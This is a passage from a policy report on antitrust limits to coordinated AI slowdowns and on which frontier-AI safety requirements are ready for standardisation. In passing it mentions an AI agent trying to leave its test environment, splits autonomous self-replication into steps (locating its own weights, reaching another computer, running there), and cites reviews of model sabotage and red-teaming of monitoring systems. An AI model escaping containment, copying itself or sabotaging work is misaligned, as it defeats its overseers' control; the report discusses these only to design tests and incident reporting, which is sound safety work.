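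The boundary isn't exact. Three developers could set a pass mark that none of their next models could meet, and the "test" would then delay them all. A court would probably look at how they chose the mark. Records showing that independent scientists set it for safety reasons would be valuable evidence.

Proving that a delay made people safer might not be enough to defend it under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price for a project. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap and dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider whether this was true, because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can change that.

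There is also good reason to distrust agreements to delay, because companies that can jointly postpone a dangerous product could use the same kind of agreement to postpone an expensive safeguard. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, including by coordinating when they would install them. The companies settled without a trial.

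Encouragement from officials doesn't make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known of and approved their plan to support petrol prices. The companies that signed the White House accord can meet to discuss audits with little risk, but the president's signature wouldn't protect them if they also agreed on release dates.

### The dispute over an exemption

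On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development and asked for antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate it. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported a slowdown. Nine days later a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development at the expense of their paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public statements by several chief executives in support of the same idea don't by themselves prove an agreement, and a court dismissed TruePosition's first complaint for a similar lack of facts.

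The government was skeptical. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson's personal view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, by October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Ferguson is now a vice-chair of the task force that set the accord's deadlines, so the companies can at least ask him directly what he would accept.

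Commentators disagree about how much antitrust law prevents. Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other developers about security problems. But Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share information supports Miller's view, at least for large companies with many lawyers. Antitrust law explains the lack of a joint slowdown much better than it explains the lack of a common test.

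Members of Congress from both parties had proposed exemptions before Amodei's appeal. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered by Representative Latta of Ohio in June, would protect companies that share information about AI security risks in good faith, or that coordinate delays solely to reduce those risks. On 23 July Senators Schiff, a Democrat, and Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). A companion bill in the House had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026).

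Under the Senate bill, companies that wanted to coordinate a delay would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the scope of the delay, according to a summary by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for security. This would make secret deals harder to defend. But a developer wouldn't know whether its delay was legal until after a lawsuit, so a cautious company might still not take part.

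Antitrust agencies could help without a new law. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to explicitly protect joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. An article in Lawfare suggests that the agencies could at least announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

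Antitrust experts seem to prefer this approach. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel about it in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common answer was that developers need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. Several experts mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned of a long history of anticompetitive standards that industries had justified as safety measures. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, arguing that developers had shown they wouldn't make it safe on their own.

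A review letter would suit the planned authority, which could describe its tests, voting rules and members and learn of any objection before it started work. But such a letter doesn't stop customers or rivals from suing. A statute requiring the test would protect developers better, because a company that obeys the law doesn't need an agreement with its competitors. The authority could write the test, and an agency could decide whether to delay the release of a model that failed.

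### The European position

An American exemption wouldn't protect developers from EU competition law, which applies to agreements that affect customers in Europe, wherever the companies are based. That law expressly covers agreements to limit technical development. Companies can defend such an agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place.

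Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally raises no antitrust concern if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, access to the standard is on fair terms, and nobody has to comply. 3GPP meets these conditions fairly well. An authority that punished members for breaking its rules would not, though it could still argue that its benefits justified the rules.

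A case about diesel cars shows which kinds of cooperation between competitors the Commission punishes and which it allows. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on the size of the tanks for a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust gases, and assured each other that none would clean its exhaust much better than the law required. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement. The Commission did not object to the companies' work on a standard filler neck for the tanks or on quality standards for the fluid.

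AI developers could likewise agree on a test format or a minimum pass mark with little antitrust risk, provided each remained free to do better. Agreeing not to exceed the minimum would get them into legal trouble. It would also hurt the public, since some of the best safeguards so far have come from one developer trying to outdo the others.

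## Which AI safety requirements are ready to be standardised

Competition law leaves AI developers plenty of room to agree on tests, reports and minimum safeguards, but they still need requirements that are suitable for a standard. A requirement is ready if experts broadly accept its content and an outsider can check whether a company meets it. Incident forms and model documentation are already close to meeting both conditions. Rules on how dangerous a model may be before its developer must withhold it are much further from meeting them.

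### What 50 interviewees said

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, work for competing organisations, or use the standards in government and business. They focused on fairness in language models. For example, a model that sorts applications for engineering jobs may prefer men's names because employers hired more men in the past.

The interviewees generally respected bodies like ISO but described four obstacles, including getting companies to adopt the standards. Industry groups and government institutes publish similar documents, and many interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. Certifying a model may also achieve little if the developer changes it soon afterwards, so some thought it better to certify the company.

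Another obstacle was that engineers on a standards committee can agree more easily on how to measure unequal treatment than on how much of it is unfair. Under an American rule of thumb, it is a warning sign if a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most favoured group's rate. For example, if 50% of men pass a screening, a pass rate below 40% for women is a warning sign. One interviewee said that British equality law would forbid a system that followed this rule.

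Participation is also uneven. The ISO/IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries, but one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the work. Some large technology companies place experts in several national delegations, which lets them influence more than one country's vote. OpenAI and several other advanced AI developers are largely absent, because they have no tradition of taking part and can sell their models without these standards.

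The last obstacle was slow progress. Attempts to fix participation slowed the group further, because new members joined late and reopened questions that it had nearly settled.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should handle established, "trailing-edge" matters, such as how a company manages risk. They say faster organisations, such as AI safety institutes and industry consortia, should write the "leading-edge" specifications, such as how to test the newest models. Dimensions and performance requirements are enough to build a shipping container, but an AI standard needs a more detailed layer below it that changes more often.

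There are two reasons to keep the formal standards bodies rather than replace them altogether, as the IETF largely did for the internet. Standards meant to prevent harm need more outside pressure than internet standards did, and the formal bodies already have links with governments and certifiers.

Roberts and Ziosi didn't design their fairness study to apply to every part of advanced AI. Three of the obstacles it describes (adoption, participation and speed) come mostly from institutions and the market, so they should also affect standards on catastrophic risk. The disagreement over values would be different. Countries dispute what fairness requires, but hardly anyone thinks a model should help a stranger make a pathogen, so countries would argue about how small the chance of that has to be.

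Catastrophic risk is also harder to measure, because researchers can't count the epidemics a model might cause the way they can count how many women it rejects. The study is therefore good evidence that ISO would be too slow to write tests for frontier models, but weaker evidence on whether a faster body could write good ones.

### Developers' frameworks compared with older standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The standards include ISO 31000, which any organisation can use, its AI version ISO/IEC 23894, and a standard for medical devices. Both the frameworks and the standards make someone responsible for risk, describe how to assess it and require action when it is too high. The table shows what each tends to do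 better.

| Step | The standards | The developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility | Separate managing risk from overseeing it | Often include incident reporting and outside testing |
| Decide what is too risky | Consider the severity and likelihood of harm | Set thresholds for specific AI capabilities |
| Find risks | Require a broad search for sources of harm | Name particular catastrophic risks |
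| Analyse risks | Combine several methods into an estimate of risk | Use quick tests to decide when a model needs deeper ones |
| Reduce risks | Require a plan and a check of the remaining risk | Name safeguards made for AI, such as misuse filters |

The largest gap in developers' frameworks is between test results and risk. A developer might report that its model answered 80% of a set of expert questions about viruses, but its framework would not show how much more likely an attack had become. Aviation, by contrast, has a numerical limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

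Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the rigour of the standards with the detail of the frameworks. This should work for responsibilities and records, where the standards draw on decades of experience. Risk estimates will be harder, because a standard can require a developer to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe but can't supply the data. Aircraft engineers can test parts until they fail and study past accidents, while AI developers have little comparable data.

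### Where the developers' thresholds differ

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for models in use, and eleven described measures to protect model weights from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and only seven said they would try to bring out a model's full abilities during tests.

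Nearly all the frameworks that set thresholds cover biological weapons, but they define the threshold differently. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework in this table.

| Developer | Who gets the help | How much help crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Significantly" helps them obtain and use a weapon |
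| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" help with a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | Adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI |
| Microsoft, "High" | People with a science education, for known threats | "Meaningful uplift" |
| Meta | Several groups, from small unskilled cells to well-resourced experts | Depends on how far the model "uniquely" enables an attack |

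The comparison in the last column can change whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a new model gives a science graduate the same dangerous help that a rival's model already gives. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare their models with a world without modern AI, so the new model could still cross their thresholds. Under Meta's definition it might not, because it wouldn't be the only model that made the attack possible. If every developer used Meta's comparison, each could cite the others' models as a reason its own didn't cross the threshold.

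Developers also disagree about how bad an outcome has to be to count as severe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths, while xAI used more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. An attack of this kind that killed 500 people would meet xAI's definition, but the deaths alone would not meet OpenAI's.

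Stelling and her colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall. It would have scored 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. So developers could agree on much better governance by copying each other, but better risk analysis would require methods that none of them had published.

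The exact scores depend on judgement. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, while two other assessments ranked Google DeepMind higher. The scores also measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But the quotations behind the scores support the main finding. No framework gave a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past them, and none explained how the company decided how much risk to accept.

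More recent reviews describe similar gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks also differ in how often developers test and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

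### Sorting the requirements

The table applies the two tests to six kinds of requirement. The ratings are approximate, and most of the requirements have an easier part that a standards body could start with.

| Requirement | Do experts agree on the content? | Can an outsider check it? | What a body could standardise now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report formats | Mostly | Yes for the form, partly for completeness | The form and deadlines |
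| Model documentation | Mostly | Yes, with access to records | Required fields |
| Security of model weights | On basic measures | Mostly | A minimum level |
| Dangerous-capability tests | On some general principles | Partly | How to run and report a test |
| Capability thresholds | On the main dangers, not the levels | Rarely | Definitions |
| Conditions for release | No | Only the procedure | A written safety argument and outside review |

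NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) sorted topics by how urgently the world needs a standard and how mature the science is. In April 2025, after a change of administration, Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) reissued the plan with only minor editorial changes.

**Incident reports.** NIST puts incident response plans in its top group, "urgently needed and ready for standardization". Cybersecurity and healthcare offer models to copy, and the OECD has worked on defining an AI incident. The general risk standards that Ziosi and colleagues examined don't explicitly cover incident reporting, so a new standard would fill a gap.

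The hardest part of standardising incident reports is deciding what to report. If an AI agent tries to leave its test environment and a filter stops it, nobody is harmed, but other developers would want to know. A standards body could require a short report for such near misses and a full one for actual harm. All developers could then use the same fields for the model version, the safeguards in place and how they discovered the problem.

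**Model documentation.** For years, researchers have studied documents such as model cards, which describe a model's training, abilities and test results. In July 2026 NIST published a full draft standard for public documentation of models and datasets, which lists fields that developers should or could include. An auditor can check many of these fields against the developer's records.

The draft leaves out complete systems, meaning a model with its filters, instructions and other software. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, objected that many serious risks arise from how these parts interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. This omission is serious for frontier AI because some safeguards, like the app instructions that fixed weaknesses in Fable 5, aren't part of the model.

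**Security of weights.** Much ordinary cybersecurity practice applies directly to AI companies, and the large majority of frameworks already cover weight security. Google DeepMind's framework refers to security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, and other developers could adopt the same scale. But developers don't agree on what level of security is needed. G42, a developer based in Abu Dhabi, wanted it to be highly unlikely that even government-backed attackers could get the weights of its most dangerous models. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI declined to say what level would be enough.

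Outsiders can test security directly. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. An audit could include a similar exercise. The exercise can't prove that no other weaknesses exist, so the standard should also specify how quickly a developer must fix those the testers find.

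The general principles of capability testing are closer to being ready for standardisation than the detailed methods. NIST considers some principles ready, such as showing that a test measures what it is supposed to. It wants more research before anyone standardises red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. It places shared test datasets in a later group because experts first have to agree on what to test and how.

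A test can also be easier to run than to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that can't answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily able to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti suggests starting with evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial in which only some of the non-experts can use the model, and then designing a practical test that comes as close to it as possible.

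*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes dividing each dangerous ability into the smaller skills it requires. To copy itself without permission, for instance, a model would have to find its own weights, gain access to another computer and start running there. Experts may agree more easily on tests for each step than on whether a model "could replicate autonomously". Pistillo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum first agree on a list of these skills and a formal body take it over later. However, the list could miss an unexpected route to the same danger, and a model that can do every step separately may still fail to combine them.

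For now, a standards body could at least specify how developers run and report tests. Every developer would have to disclose the number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools the model had.

**Capability thresholds.** Developers agree on the main dangers. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) finds a strong consensus that help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons belongs in the highest category of risk, but no specific measurements to go with it. The British government once suggested that several observers with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model has met a threshold. Most of the biological thresholds above would fail this test, because two experts could easily disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help.

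A standards body could define the hypothetical attacker, the baseline for comparison and the outcomes that count as severe, without setting a pass mark. Once developers used the same definitions, outsiders could see which of them accepted the most risk.

Standardising a requirement takes agreement on the limit as well as a way to measure it. Some proposed treaties would regulate any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, which an inspector can estimate fairly easily. But experts disagree about where to set the limit, partly because the amount of computing is only a rough indicator of danger. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the limit ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ basic calculations, a factor of 10,000.

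**Conditions for release.** Most frameworks say that the developer will hold back a model if its safeguards are inadequate, but many use phrases like "may consider" for the most important decisions. People also disagree about the burden of proof. Righetti looks for evidence strong enough to show that a model is dangerous, while some treaty advocates want developers to prove that it is safe. If the evidence is inconclusive, only the first approach allows the release.

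A standard could require the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, with evidence for each step. Outsiders can check such an argument even when no single test can show whether the risk is acceptable. In March 2026, for instance, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or its developer's work. The standard could require this kind of review before every major release, but it would still leave open how convincing the argument has to be.

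### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Engineers can sometimes estimate a risk, but the estimate doesn't determine whether people should accept the risk. Suppose experts agreed that releasing a model would create a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that killed a million people, or an average of 100 deaths a year. If the model also helped doctors save 200 lives a year, some people would want it released, while others would refuse any avoidable chance of a disaster that large. More research on the model wouldn't settle this disagreement.

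This is a strong argument for leaving the decision to elected governments. Most of the people at risk are neither customers nor shareholders of the developer, but they can vote. Governments also decide how much risk to accept from aircraft, medicines and power stations, and mobile network designers don't set the limits on radiation from phones. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also had doubts about letting standards bodies settle ethical questions, because these bodies' procedures require members to present disagreements as technical ones.

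The argument for letting developers set the limits is that nobody else knows enough to do it. They see a model months before the public does, and some say they can bring out its abilities better than outside testers. A legislature might choose a limit that no test can measure, or one that covers last year's dangers but not this year's. Governments have conflicts of interest too, as they did over weak phone ciphers.

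But knowing a risk best doesn't give someone the right to impose it on others. A surgeon usually understands the dangers of an operation better than the patient, but the patient still decides whether to have it. It makes sense to require developers to explain the risks and help design the tests, because they know the risks best, but to have someone else choose the limit, because developers have a financial interest in the result.

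Developers currently choose most of their own risk levels, even under European and Californian law. The European code of practice requires only that these levels be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The California State Assembly's analysis calls the Californian law a "very light-touch approach". The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework, so a company risks less by making vague promises than precise ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of such laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that stricter American bills had mostly failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed.

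Developers haven't done much to involve the public either. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, almost every company scored zero on seeking outside guidance about how much risk to accept.

### Ways to divide the work

Several proposals divide the work between governments and private bodies. NIST's "zero drafts" apply this division to writing standards. The agency publishes a concept paper, invites public comments and writes as complete a draft as possible. It then offers the draft to a private standards body, which can change it before adopting it. People without the time or money to attend committee meetings can therefore influence the text early, and the committee starts from a draft that many of them have already criticised.

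NIST's web page on the project dates from March 2025, and the first full draft appeared 16 months later, in July 2026. If a standards body accepted the final version in January 2027 and followed ISO's shortest schedule, the standard would come out in mid-2028. That would be soon enough for documentation, where the main fields change slowly, but too late for a test of a particular model.

Zero drafts also don't address how much risk is acceptable. The planned draft on testing will offer a general framework in which each organisation sets its own requirements, and NIST says the draft won't focus on specific methods. A separate NIST draft from August 2026 helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of using "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Companies that use AI for very different purposes need this flexibility,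 but frontier developers that sell competing general-purpose models could use the same test. Outsiders can't easily compare the models otherwise.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation that would set standards and certify states instead of companies. Each state would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the state's rules and enforcement met the standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

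The trade restrictions would create an incentive like the one in telecom, because a country that ignored the standard would lose customers. Certifying a state's system of regulation could also spare developers from showing their models to foreign inspectors. But the threat of restrictions would be weakest against the countries with the best models. If the United States refused to join, the members would have to give up many of those models to punish it, and they might decide instead that American safety rules were good enough.

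Private auditors and government testers could divide the testing according to how dangerous and secret it is. Some researchers would let accredited private auditors run routine tests that need no more access than an ordinary customer has. Government testers with security clearances would handle the most serious risks, for which they may need to examine a model's internal workings. A government might allow only its own institute to do this, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results, much as the two phone certification schemes accept each other's test data.

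An elected government could set the acceptable level of risk by deciding which harms count as severe and how likely they are allowed to be. A standards body would then turn that decision into tests, and developers would choose the safeguards. For example, a legislature might decide that no release may add more than one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills over 1,000 people. No current test can measure such a small probability, so the body's experts would have to estimate how each test result relates to it, and publish their estimates, reasons and disagreements.

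Some of those disagreements would be very large. If one expert put the added risk from a new model at one in 1,000 and another at one in ten million, averaging them would be a poor way to decide. Officials would have to say in advance how cautious to be, for instance by requiring developers to hold back a model if any one of several independent experts estimated that its risk exceeded the limit. Developers would probably object that one pessimist could then stop a useful product, and governments would have to decide whether to accept that.
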